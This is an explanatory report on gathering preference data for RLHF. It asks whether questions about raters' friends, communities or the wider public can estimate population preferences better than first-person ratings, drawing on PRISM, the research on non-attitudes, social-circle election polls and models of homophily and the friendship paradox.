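# Asking people about their communities rather than themselves to elicit pluralistic AI preferences

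## First-person ratings and questions about other people

Companies train AI chatbots partly on preference data, which are human judgments about which of several answers is better. The people who supply these judgments, usually paid raters, nearly always answer a first-person question about which answer they prefer. Survey researchers also ask respondents what their friends, their neighbours or the public think. For some purposes, such as election forecasting, these reports describe a population better than the respondents' own answers do. Whether the same holds for judgments of AI answers is mostly unknown, because the evidence comes largely from elections, social surveys and the labelling of online content, and few researchers have tried such questions when collecting preference data.

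### How raters' choices train a model

Developers use preference data to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and train another model, the reward model, on them. Third, they generate many answers with the language model, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

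For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. Answer A lays out the main arguments on both sides without taking a side. Answer B argues that terminally ill adults should be free to choose it. A rater picks one answer or marks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers often reduce these scale ratings to a win for A or B before they train the reward model.

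The reward model gives every answer a single number, r. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers fit the model so that this formula gives high probability to the choices raters actually made. If 60% of raters pick A, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If 90% pick A, it is about 2.2. The scores therefore partly reflect how divided the raters were. But the last training step pushes the language model towards the higher score in both cases, so the 40% who wanted B may have little effect on the finished chatbot.

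OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern for this recipe. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair within each ranking (nine answers yield 36 pairs). RLHF is now one of several stages in a model's later training, and AI judges supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI costs less than a cent. He still expects large projects to need human data, which he describes as noisy but low in bias. How biased the data is depends heavily on who the raters are.

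### Which kinds of pluralism need population estimates

Training towards one score works well enough where people broadly agree, but they do not broadly agree about assisted dying. Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems reflect the range of values in a population rather than a single average. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it.

An Overton-pluralistic model includes all the reasonable views in its response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers from a requested perspective, such as that of a Catholic or a libertarian. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each possible answer as often as members of a given population would. If 60% of a country's adults would answer the question about assisted dying the way A does, the model answers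 that way in 60% of its runs.

Only the distributional form needs population estimates by definition, because the developer has to match the model's answers to the share of people who would give each one. Sorensen and colleagues concede that these figures may not exist for many open-ended questions. Estimates can also help with the other forms. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling as one way to decide which views to include in an Overton-pluralistic response, with a minimum level of support for inclusion. A developer who steers a model towards a group has to know how that group would answer, including where its members disagree.

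### Four questions about one pair of answers

A researcher who wants such estimates could ask raters any of four questions about the two answers on assisted dying.

| Question | Name | What the rater has to know |
|---|---|---|
| "Which do you prefer?" | First-person question | Their own preference |
| "What share of your friends would prefer A?" | Social-circle question | The views of people they know |
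| "What share of people in your country would prefer A?" | Expectation question | The views of a population made up mostly of strangers |
| "How would a religious conservative choose?" | Vicarious annotation, if the rater is not a religious conservative | How members of a named group judge such answers |

A first-person question produces one vote per rater, so a developer needs many raters to estimate a share. A social-circle question produces a share from a single rater, as does an expectation question in the form above, though pollsters also ask "Which side will win?", which produces a single choice. Vicarious annotation usually produces one label for a whole group, which hides any disagreement within it. For example, some religious conservatives might prefer A for its neutrality, while others might object that it treats the matter as open.

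None of these questions is about which answer would be better for society. A rater might believe that most of their neighbours would choose B but that a chatbot should give A. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that even in ordinary comparisons, a rater who picks one of two answers has no way to show whether the choice expresses a personal preference or a view of the public good.

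*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who are evidence about a community because they are a representative sample of it and raters who are evidence because they are good at detecting what it believes. First-person questions depend on how representative the raters are, while questions about other people depend on how well raters can detect the community's beliefs. A rater who belongs in a representative sample can still be bad at detecting what the community believes.

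### What a first-person dataset contains

The PRISM dataset shows how much information first-person questions can gather. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. Participants began with a survey in which they gave their demographic details, said how they used chatbots, described their own values, and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave.

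Most of them (1,396) then held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, although the researchers asked for two conversations about something that mattered to the participant's values and two about something on which people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree. Up to four models replied to each opening message. The participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was stored as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the top-scoring model, and at the end the participant rated possible reasons for the choice and wrote comments. Each score is linked to the participant's profile, so a developer can compare how different groups scored replies on the 22 topics that the researchers found in the prompts. For example, they can compare religious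 and irreligious participants' scores for replies about the ethics of death and killing.

No model satisfied everyone. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when it appeared among the opening replies. The written instructions also varied. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted all 1,500 by the values they mention and found that truthfulness, at 49%, was the only value that more than a quarter of participants requested. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to voice unpopular views.

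Later datasets add to this design. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four answers to each prompt and also rate, or write, criteria for a good answer, which gives some record of why they ranked the answers as they did. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from raters in five countries. They also found that when they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional, more religious values. Prompting a model to write four answers together, with diverse values, raised the figure to 60%. Changing the question put to raters cannot fix this lack of variety. If neither answer about assisted dying includes a religious objection, raters cannot choose one that does, whether for themselves,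 for their friends or for anybody else.

### Where a first-person rating goes wrong

Suppose a developer wants to estimate what share of a country's adults would prefer answer A, and asks a panel of raters which answer they prefer. The estimate can be wrong because the panel is unrepresentative, because raters answer dishonestly or have no preference, or because of chance.

Selection bias is error that comes from who is asked. InstructGPT's developers chose their contractors partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cut-off at 75%. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it is a poor way to learn what a public thinks. Kirk and colleagues recruited far more broadly, yet their participants all speak English and still skew White, Western and educated. In their simulation, non-White participants were worse off when 100 White participants chose a model for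 everyone than when a representative 100 chose. Asking participants about other people could reduce selection bias, because a panel with few old or devout members may still include many people who know some. How much this helps depends on homophily, the tendency of people to have contacts who resemble them.

Raters can answer dishonestly without deliberately lying. A rater who agrees with B may choose A because it looks more reasonable to whoever reads the ratings, which is called social desirability bias. Paid work adds another pressure, and Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters who are told to apply a given set of preferences follow the instructions or their own values. A report about friends reveals less about the rater, so it could in principle be franker.

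First-person ratings are noisy both because samples differ by chance and because individuals are inconsistent. If 60% of a population prefers an answer, an estimate of that share from 100 randomly chosen raters has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. In PRISM, results from random samples of 100 people were too noisy to give a clear order among the ten best models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters faced the same choices again three days later and picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Ten people are too few to establish a general rate, and the figure doesn't separate momentary slips from views that were never stable.

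Social-circle questions could reduce the sampling part of this error. If each of the 100 raters reported accurately on ten friends drawn at random from the population, the panel would cover 1,000 people and the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points. The true gain is smaller because friends are not random draws and raters guess at much of what their friends think. First-person ratings don't have this guessing error, so a developer benefits from social-circle questions only if they remove more error than the guessing adds.

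### Ratings with no view behind them

Other raters hold no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not record a preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from public opinion research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway.

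Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. In 25 cases, they judged that the content offered no basis for a stable preference. For example, one person scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, they concluded that the rater had formed a preference on the spot. One participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. A rater could easily waver in the same way over Answer A on assisted dying.

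The researchers selected those 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the counts describe the kinds of inconsistency but not how common it is. A better estimate of how common it is comes from near-identical pairs scored by the same person, about 20% of which differed by 15 points or more. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because PRISM participants scored an opening reply alongside up to three others, and a dull greeting can look better or worse depending on the other replies.

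Their most consequential result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random draw of all the prompts that person had rated. A ratio near 1 suggests that the theme made no difference to the scores. Filtering out raters with high ratios flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and, according to the paper's abstract, moved mean ratings by over 13 points.

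The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm scores, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much. The flips come from simulated panels of five, which are unstable however the raters are chosen. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only consistent raters took part and for 11 when only inconsistent ones did. The ratio also counts it as inconsistency when a rater sees a real difference between a mild prompt and a severe one on the same theme. Still, the less consistent raters were clearly more lenient (the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm score was −0.65), so their ratings do not cancel out as random noise would. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so they offer no easy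 way to screen raters. Whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model is untested.

Asking about other people does not by itself solve the problem of people having no view. A rater with no opinion on the two answers about assisted dying may also have no idea which one friends would choose, but must still enter a number. The rater will base it on whatever comes to mind, perhaps a recent news story, one talkative relative, or a passing reaction to the wording of answer A that the rater then attributes to everyone else. The friends may have no view either, in which case even a perceptive rater can only predict what they would say if forced to choose, and that prediction reveals little about their values.

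Accurate reports of the share of people who prefer A will average 50% if half a population firmly prefers A and half firmly prefers B, but also if nobody has a view and people would choose at random. A soft label, which is a training label that records this share rather than a single winner, would be the same in both cases, so a developer could train a model to represent a disagreement that does not exist.

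Offering a "don't know" option gives some protection, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that it dramatically changes the distribution of survey answers. They also recommend showing each rater 5–8% of the items twice, at an estimated extra cost of $250 on a $5,000 project. Developers could apply the same check to questions about other people, although it would catch only unstable answers. A rater who twice reports that 90% of religious conservatives would reject answer B may still be repeating a stereotype.

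## How well questions about others predict elections

Elections are a good test of questions about other people because officials eventually count the votes. Researchers can ask the same respondents how they plan to vote and how people in their social circle plan to vote, then check which answers came closer to the result. These studies show what questions about others can do in a favorable setting, but they measure votes rather than judgments of AI answers.

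### The American and French polls of 2016 and 2017

A team led by Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute added questions about respondents' social circles to three national polls. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the research company GfK polled 1,822 people and the University of Southern California (USC) polled 2,229. The French pollster BVA polled 1,003 people before the first round of France's 2017 presidential election.

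In the American polls, respondents thought of their "social contacts", meaning adult friends, relatives, colleagues and other acquaintances they had communicated with in the past month. They estimated what percentage of these contacts were likely to vote, and what percentage of the likely voters would choose each candidate. The French version asked the same two questions about the respondent's "entourage". The researchers weighted each report by the first answer, so a respondent who expected 90% of contacts to vote counted twice as much as one who expected 45%. For comparison, GfK and BVA asked respondents which candidate they themselves would choose, while USC asked for the percentage chance that they would vote for each one.

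| 2016 popular vote (%) | Result | GfK, first-person | GfK, social-circle | USC, first-person | USC, social-circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 48.2 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Trump | 46.1 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Others | 5.7 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 5.1 |

The social-circle question reduced the average error across the three rows from 3.3 to 1.6 points in the GfK poll, but only from 2.3 to 2.2 in the USC poll. About nine-tenths of the GfK improvement came from the minor candidates, whose vote the first-person question overstated by 4.9 points and the social-circle question by 0.4. In both polls, the social-circle question predicted the gap between Clinton and Trump less accurately than the first-person question did. Clinton finished 2.1 points ahead. GfK's first-person answers put her ahead by 3.0 points and its social-circle answers by 6.5. In the USC poll, the first-person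 answers put Trump ahead by 1.5 points and the social-circle answers by 3.9. A rater comparing two AI answers has only two options, so the poor result for the two main candidates may be more relevant to AI preferences than the improvement for minor ones.

The state results were more encouraging. In the eleven states the researchers had listed as swing states, asking about social circles instead of respondents' own intentions raised the number called correctly from five to nine in the GfK poll and from seven to eight in the USC poll. An average of thousands of ordinary state polls got six right. USC's social-circle question was also the only one of the four questions to predict an Electoral College majority for Trump. But eleven states are a small test, especially since polling errors in similar states tend to go the same way, and the samples averaged only 27 respondents per state for GfK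 and 44 for USC. Across all states, the ordinary polls were right 90% of the time, compared with 67% and 77% for the two social-circle questions.

In France, the social-circle question had an error of 1.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second, compared with 1.6 and 4.2 for the first-person question. Social-circle answers also implied a first-round turnout of 75%, close to the actual 76%, while first-person answers implied 90%. However, an average of 20 ordinary polls predicted the first-round vote shares better than either BVA question, with an error of 0.8 points.

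### How much a report about friends adds to the sample

Social-circle estimates also varied less by chance. In the GfK poll, the standard error of Clinton's share was 0.78 points for the social-circle question and 1.22 for the first-person question. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a pollster who wanted to get from 1.22 to 0.78 with first-person questions alone would need a sample larger by a factor of

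(1.22 / 0.78)² ≈ 2.4

That means about 4,460 respondents instead of 1,822. The same calculation for the USC poll (0.92 against 1.35) gives a factor of about 2.2. These factors are far below the number of people a typical respondent knows, partly because people tend to know others like themselves (homophily).

The standard error can be small even when respondents know nothing about how their friends will vote. If every respondent guessed that half their friends would vote for Clinton, it would be zero. The standard error also doesn't account for errors that respondents share. GfK's first-person estimate of Clinton's vote was 2.0 points too low, and its social-circle estimate was 2.0 points too high. The first-person estimate's 95% confidence interval, about 43.8% to 48.6%, included her actual 48.2%, but the social-circle interval, about 48.7% to 51.7%, did not. A developer who treated reports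 about friends as extra respondents could therefore become more confident in an inaccurate estimate.

### Later elections

Researchers have since repeated the comparison in several countries. Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues tested whether people could still keep track of their contacts' choices among 13 Dutch or eight Swedish parties (*Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, 2022). Olsson, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues studied the American elections of 2018 and 2020 (*Combining survey questions with a Bayesian bootstrap method yields accurate election forecasts*, 2022). The figures for Austria's 2024 election come from a news article by the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna (*Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump*, 2025).

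The table shows errors in percentage points. The average covers all parties or candidates, including "other", and the lead is the gap between the top two. For 2018 and 2020, the table uses the last poll before the vote. Some errors were calculated for this report from the published vote shares.

| Poll | Respondents | Average error, first-person | Average error, social-circle | Error in lead, first-person | Error in lead, social-circle |
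|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016, GfK | 1,822 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| US 2016, USC | 2,229 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| France 2017, first round | 1,003 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| France 2017, second round | 1,003 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| Netherlands 2017 | 2,230 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Sweden 2018 | 1,963 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| US House 2018 | 5,038 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| US 2020 | 4,835 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
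| Austria 2024 | 990 | 3.0 | 1.9 | – | – |

The social-circle question had the smaller average error in eight of the nine rows and the smaller error in the lead in five of eight. This is a good record, but it does not support Galesic's statement to CSH that questions about others were "always better" than first-person questions in the same survey. In 2018, for example, respondents expected 6.6% of their contacts' votes to go to minor parties, which won 1.7%.

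The largest error in the Dutch poll was for the Labour Party, which won 5.7% of the vote. First-person answers gave it 10.2% and social-circle answers 14.0%. Labour was losing support rapidly at the time, falling from 38 seats to 9, and the poll took place more than a month before the election. Respondents may have remembered which of their friends had always voted Labour without yet knowing that those friends were leaving the party. Reports about other people may be out of date when opinion changes quickly.

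In the 2020 US election, the accuracy of questions about others depended on what they were used to predict. Biden won the popular vote by 4.5 points. In the final poll, first-person answers put him ahead by 9.3 points and social-circle answers by 3.4, while the average of national polls had him ahead by 8.0. But Galesic and Bruine de Bruin reported after the election that their social-circle and expectation questions had both pointed to a narrow Trump win in the Electoral College. They had too few respondents in each state for good state forecasts. The questions about others still seemed to have a lower average error on the margins within states, but small errors in close states were enough to produce the wrong winner.

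Other pollsters have had less success. *Poll Problems* (2022), a post on a sociology blog, discusses the pollster Marist's attempt to ask about other people's votes before the 2022 midterm elections. In a comment on the post, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that "nobody thought Republicans were +12 or +16" and wondered who the respondents' friends and family were. A blog comment is weak evidence about a poll, but most of the successes come from one group of researchers, who used large and carefully recruited panels.

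The evidence from the US in 2024 is also thin. Galesic told CSH that the social-circle question again beat the first-person question, but the article gives no American figures. Ordinary polls had also left less error to correct, since the American pollsters' association, AAPOR, judged them largely accurate in its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025). The election made such questions famous through one winning bet on a close race, which is weak evidence for a method. A French trader known as Théo won $85 million by betting on Trump, and *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024) quotes a report that he had relied on polls asking how respondents' neighbours would vote.

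### Why friends' votes might be informative

Galesic's team proposed several reasons for the gains, the simplest being that reports about contacts reduce selection bias. Olsson and colleagues tested this by asking 5,351 panel members about the ages and education of their contacts. Young people and people with less education were under-represented among the respondents, even after weighting, but their shares among the respondents' contacts were closer to census figures. Respondents whose contacts better matched their state in age and education also gave reports closer to the state's result. This is probably the most useful finding in the election research for a developer whose raters are mostly young graduates. However, the panel was recruited at random from US addresses, and the contacts of people who signed up to a crowdwork site may be less varied.

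Another proposed reason is that such reports reduce social desirability bias, which should matter most for controversial parties. The Dutch and Swedish polls offer little support for this explanation. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy for either country's main populist party, and Swedish respondents' own answers overstated the populist vote.

What respondents say about their friends may also predict changes in their own votes. Galesic's team followed 1,263 USC respondents from August 2016 until after the election. Their reports about contacts had swung towards Trump by September, while their own stated intentions still favoured Clinton in the final week. Respondents who disagreed with their circle were less likely to vote as they had planned. Social influence could explain this, but some of these respondents were less committed from the start, and others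 may have projected their own doubts onto their friends. Whatever the cause, the pattern is more useful to a pollster predicting a later vote than to an AI developer, who usually wants to know what raters and their communities prefer now.

### Asking about the whole electorate

Expectation questions, usually about who will win, have a much longer history than social-circle questions. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared asking people who would win with asking how they would vote in American presidential elections between 1952 and 2008. Its main data came from a long-running academic survey that asked the same people how they would vote and which candidate would carry their state.

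Across 345 state races, the candidate most respondents expected to win did so in 279 (81%), while the candidate most intended to vote for won in 239 (69%). These were different candidates in about a fifth of the races, and the expected winner won roughly three-quarters of those. State samples averaged only 38 people, which favours the expectation question because first-person estimates are very noisy in such small samples. Even after the researchers corrected both forecasts for sample size and known bias, the average error in vote share was 4.2 points for expectations and 5.6 for intentions. When they applied the method to 2008, fitting it only to earlier elections, the errors were closer, at 5.6 and 6.3 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

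Rothschild and Wolfers explain the result with a simple model. Suppose each respondent conducts an informal poll of m people, including themselves, and names whichever candidate is ahead in it. In a close race, the result of a random poll of m people has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√m. The researchers estimated from the answers that respondents' impressions of the vote share had a standard deviation of 0.15. Setting the two equal gives

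m = (0.5 / 0.15)² ≈ 11

A respondent who names the likely winner is about as well informed as someone who has polled eleven random voters. The paper's better-known figure is twenty friends, which is higher because friends tend to vote alike and so provide less information than strangers. That figure depends on a further assumption about how similarly friends vote.

The researchers also made forecasts using voters from only one party. Vote-share forecasts based on the expectations of people who intended to vote Democratic had an average error of 5.0 points, compared with 5.6 points for forecasts based on people's own voting intentions in the full sample. Forecasts based on Republicans' expectations alone were about as accurate. The method's apparent resistance to selection bias depended on a large correction for partisan optimism. On average, the share of Democratic voters who expected a Democratic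 win was about 20 points too high, and the share of Republican voters who expected one was about 11 points too low. The researchers could make this correction only because they had past election results to measure the optimism against.

The winner question has another drawback for anyone who wants to know how opinion divides. If 70% of people expect a candidate to win, the candidate will not usually get 70% of the vote. Forecasters therefore convert one figure into the other with an equation fitted to past elections. PollyVote's *US 2024 -> Expectations*, a page from an election-forecasting project, gives this one for American presidential elections:

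V = 41.4 + 15.9 × E

Here E is the proportion of respondents who expect the party in office to win, and V is that party's percentage of the two-party vote. An E of 0.7 gives a forecast of 52.5%, and an E of 1 gives only 57.3%. An earlier version of the formula, fitted to 217 surveys, predicted vote shares with 51% less error than ordinary polls.

Asking respondents to estimate vote shares avoids the conversion but is harder for them. Olsson and colleagues call theirs a "state-winner" question, although it asks what percentage of voters in the respondent's state will choose each candidate. It gave the best estimates of the margin within states in both 2018 and 2020, but did less well when combined into a national forecast. In the final 2020 poll it put Biden ahead by 1.5 points, which was closer to the result than the first-person question but less accurate than the social-circle question,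 and it gave 5.8% to minor candidates who won 1.8%. In 2018 its error in the national lead was slightly larger than that of the first-person question. In 2024, according to CSH, a question of this kind slightly outperformed the social-circle question in both the US and Austria. The evidence does not show that either type is consistently better.

Expectation questions are also more exposed to errors that respondents share. In 2016, USC asked respondents for each candidate's chance of winning, and the answers averaged 53.4% for Clinton and 42.5% for Trump. Galesic's team suggests that respondents may have absorbed media forecasts of a comfortable Clinton victory. One election cannot prove a 53% forecast wrong, but the explanation is plausible because averaging removes independent mistakes, not those that come from following the same news. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated that shared information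 of this kind played only a small part in their state races, so the problem may vary between elections.

Olsson and colleagues combined all three questions into one forecast. Their method treats a respondent's estimate for the state as a mixture of the respondent's own vote, the votes of contacts, and background information such as published polls. A regression shows how strongly the estimate follows each of the first two. If it follows the report about contacts five times as strongly as the respondent's own vote, the method counts the contacts as five extra voters. It then adds up the evidence across respondents without counting the same published polls again for each one. In 2020 the forecast gave 59% of the weight to social-circle answers, 27% to expectations and 13% to first-person answers, so a report about contacts counted roughly four or five times as much as a respondent's own vote.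 The method assumes that people report accurately on their contacts and combine evidence as an ideal statistician would. The forecast put Biden ahead by 3.2 points in the final poll, about the same as the social-circle question alone.

### What makes elections a favourable case

Elections seem to suit social-circle questions partly because voters choose among a few well-known options. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that the advantage of these questions was somewhat stronger for large parties than for small ones, perhaps because people more often hear their friends discuss the large ones. A choice between two AI answers has fewer options than a Dutch election, but a preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of different pairs, whereas an election is a single choice that respondents have months to think about. Knowing which of two answers on assisted dying one's friends would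 prefer is little help in predicting their choice between two answers about a tax form.

In a set of historical polls from several countries, Rothschild and Wolfers found that asking people who they expected to win picked the winner in 83% of polls taken up to 90 days before the vote, compared with 76% for asking who they would vote for. In polls taken more than 180 days before, the expectation question was right only 48% of the time and the first-person question 63%. The researchers were unsure why, but elsewhere they suggest that the expectation question works best once voters are engaged enough to know what friends and family think. People talk about elections, but few discuss which of two chatbot answers is better, so for most judgments of AI answers, the expectation question may do as poorly as it does long before an election. It may do better when people have discussed the subject of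 the answer. Somebody who has argued with relatives about assisted dying could reasonably guess whether they would accept an answer that recommends it, but may have no idea whether they prefer bullet points or would find a neutral answer fair or evasive.

Voters often know, or think they know, how the people close to them will vote. In *Voting Friendships and Family poll results*, a YouGov survey from before the 2024 American election, at least 84% of respondents with a spouse or partner named a candidate that person would vote for. People who report a friend's vote are usually passing on a decision the friend has already made. Raters asked which of two new AI answers a friend would prefer have to imagine the friend reading both, and no election study tests how well people do that.

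Finally, election results let researchers correct their next forecast. PollyVote's equation and the adjustment for one-party samples both depend on these results. There is no equivalent result for whether one AI answer is better than another. A developer could create a substitute by asking a representative sample which answer they prefer for some of the pairs, then comparing their choices with the raters' reports about other people. Without such a benchmark, the developer could see that first-person and social-circle responses disagree but could not tell which were closer to the truth.

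## How homophily and numbers of contacts change the estimate

In the election polls, reports about friends corrected some but not all of the errors in first-person answers. How much they can correct depends partly on whom the respondents know. A little algebra shows the limits in the best case, where people report their contacts' views accurately.

### Two groups with equal numbers of contacts

Suppose everyone in a country prefers one of the two answers on assisted dying. Group A prefers answer A and group B prefers answer B. Everyone has the same number of contacts. Four shares describe the situation:

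- f is group A's share of the population.
- s is group A's share of the raters.
- a is the share of a group A member's contacts who are also in group A.
- b is the share of a group B member's contacts who are also in group B.

On average, a rater from group A reports that a share a of their contacts prefers answer A, and a rater from group B reports a share of 1 − b. The average over the whole panel is

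s × a + (1 − s)(1 − b) = (1 − b) + s(a + b − 1)

Contact is mutual, so group A has as many ties to group B as group B has to group A. With equal numbers of contacts, this means that

f(1 − a) = (1 − f)(1 − b)

In a representative panel, s equals f, and the estimate is f × a + (1 − f)(1 − b). Replacing the last term with f(1 − a) gives f × a + f(1 − a), which is f. The estimate is therefore correct however strong the homophily is. If the panel is unrepresentative, the two questions have these biases:

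First-person bias = s − f

Social-circle bias = (a + b − 1)(s − f)

Suppose 60% of the population prefers answer A but 80% of the raters do. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.7, the first-person estimate is 80% and the social-circle estimate is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 70%, so the social-circle question halves the error. The table shows the same population and raters with other levels of homophily.

| Same-group contacts, group A | Same-group contacts, group B | a + b − 1 | Social-circle estimate (truth 60%, first-person 80%) |
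|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0 | 60% |
| 70% | 55% | 0.25 | 65% |
| 80% | 70% | 0.5 | 70% |
| 96% | 94% | 0.9 | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

The quantity a + b − 1 is the difference between the two groups in the share of their circles that belongs to group A. In the first row, both groups' circles are 60% group A, so it doesn't matter who answers. In the last row, nobody knows anyone from the other group, so asking people about their friends gives the same information as asking about themselves. Under these assumptions, homophily doesn't harm the estimate from a representative sample, but it limits how much the question can correct for an unrepresentative one. This fits *On the Robustness of Social-Circle Surveys*, in which Ahlstrom-Vij argues from simulations that social-circle questions should keep their advantage despite problems with who responds.

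Panels are usually unrepresentative in age or education rather than directly in their views, but the same factor applies. Suppose a panel has 20 percentage points too many graduates, and that 70% of graduates but only 50% of other people prefer answer A. The first-person estimate is then 4 points too high. If a + b − 1 is 0.5 for education, the social-circle estimate is 2 points too high, provided that the raters' friends are typical of the education groups those friends belong to. However, a graduate's friends who left school at 16 may think more like graduates than other early school leavers do, and the social-circle question would then correct less of the error.

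A developer who asks both questions can, in principle, remove the remaining bias. The first-person answers sort raters into the two groups, and each group's reports about friends give a and b. Rearranging the equation for mutual ties gives

f = (1 − b) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

In the example this is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, whatever the mix of the panel. But when homophily is strong, the result depends on small numbers, so a small reporting error can change it a lot. With a at 0.96 and b at 0.94, the formula also gives 60%. If group A's raters overlook a quarter of the friends who disagree with them and report 0.97, the estimate rises to 67%.

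### When one group knows more people

Suppose two groups are equal in size and mix at random, but members of group A have 20 contacts each and members of group B have 10. Members of group A then fill 20 of every 30 places in people's circles, so everyone's circle is two-thirds group A on average. A social-circle question would put group A at 67% when its true share is 50%, even with no homophily and a perfectly representative panel.

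The cause is the friendship paradox, which the sociologist Scott Feld described in 1991: on average, people's friends have more friends than people do. Somebody with 20 contacts appears in 20 circles, while somebody with 10 appears in 10, so well-connected people are over-represented among friends. In the example, the average person has 15 contacts but the average contact has 16.7. This distorts estimates of opinion only if opinion is related to the number of contacts. When the researcher divides all the reported supporters by all the reported contacts, the bias in a representative sample is

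Bias = covariance of opinion and number of contacts / average number of contacts

Here opinion is 1 for people who prefer answer A and 0 for everyone else. The covariance in the example is 2.5, and dividing it by 15 gives about 0.17, the 17-point error.

The effect can be large on social media, where a few accounts have enormous audiences. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, studied about 5,600 Twitter users and the accounts they followed during 2014. Only 3.1% of people used the hashtag #ferguson, about protests over a police shooting, but on average 12.1% of the accounts a user followed had used it. Of the 1,153 popular hashtags, 865 looked more common than they were. Others, including #oscars, looked less common, partly because the people using them had few followers. Friendships are more evenly spread than Twitter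 followers, so the distortion in ordinary social circles is probably smaller. It could still matter for assisted dying if, for example, regular churchgoers know more people than others do, because their objections would then be over-represented in people's reports.

### Accepting some bias for less noise

Well-connected people are also useful respondents, because each can report on more people. *What Do Your Friends Think?* (Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy, 2018) builds a polling method on this, called neighbourhood expectation polling. The pollster asks randomly chosen friends, rather than randomly chosen people, what share of the population holds a view, and assumes they answer with the share among their own contacts. On a social network, software can find these friends by following links from account to account. In an ordinary survey, the pollster can ask each respondent to pass on one friend's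 estimate.

If opinions are distributed randomly across the network, a report from someone with d contacts has 1/d of the variance of a first-person answer. Asking people with more contacts therefore reduces the noise. But if opinion is related to the number of contacts, the estimate is biased, and the bias does not shrink as the sample grows. The method is most attractive when the sample is small and noise is a bigger problem than bias.

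In the two-group example, if people in one group have 20 contacts and people in the other have 10, a social-circle question put to a random sample has a smaller expected squared error than a first-person question only up to eight respondents. If they have 16 and 14 contacts, the bias falls to 3.3 points and the social-circle question is better up to 210 respondents. Many preference datasets have more than 210 raters, although far fewer often rate any one pair of answers.

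Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy tested their method by simulation on five real networks, including Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorships. With samples below about 50, both versions of the method had smaller errors than first-person polling. The version that asks for one friend's estimate did better at every sample size they tried, up to about 1% of the network. However, they gave each member of the network a random label instead of using real opinions, then swapped labels to create a weak relationship between label and number of contacts. Like-minded people therefore had little tendency to be friends, which favours the method.

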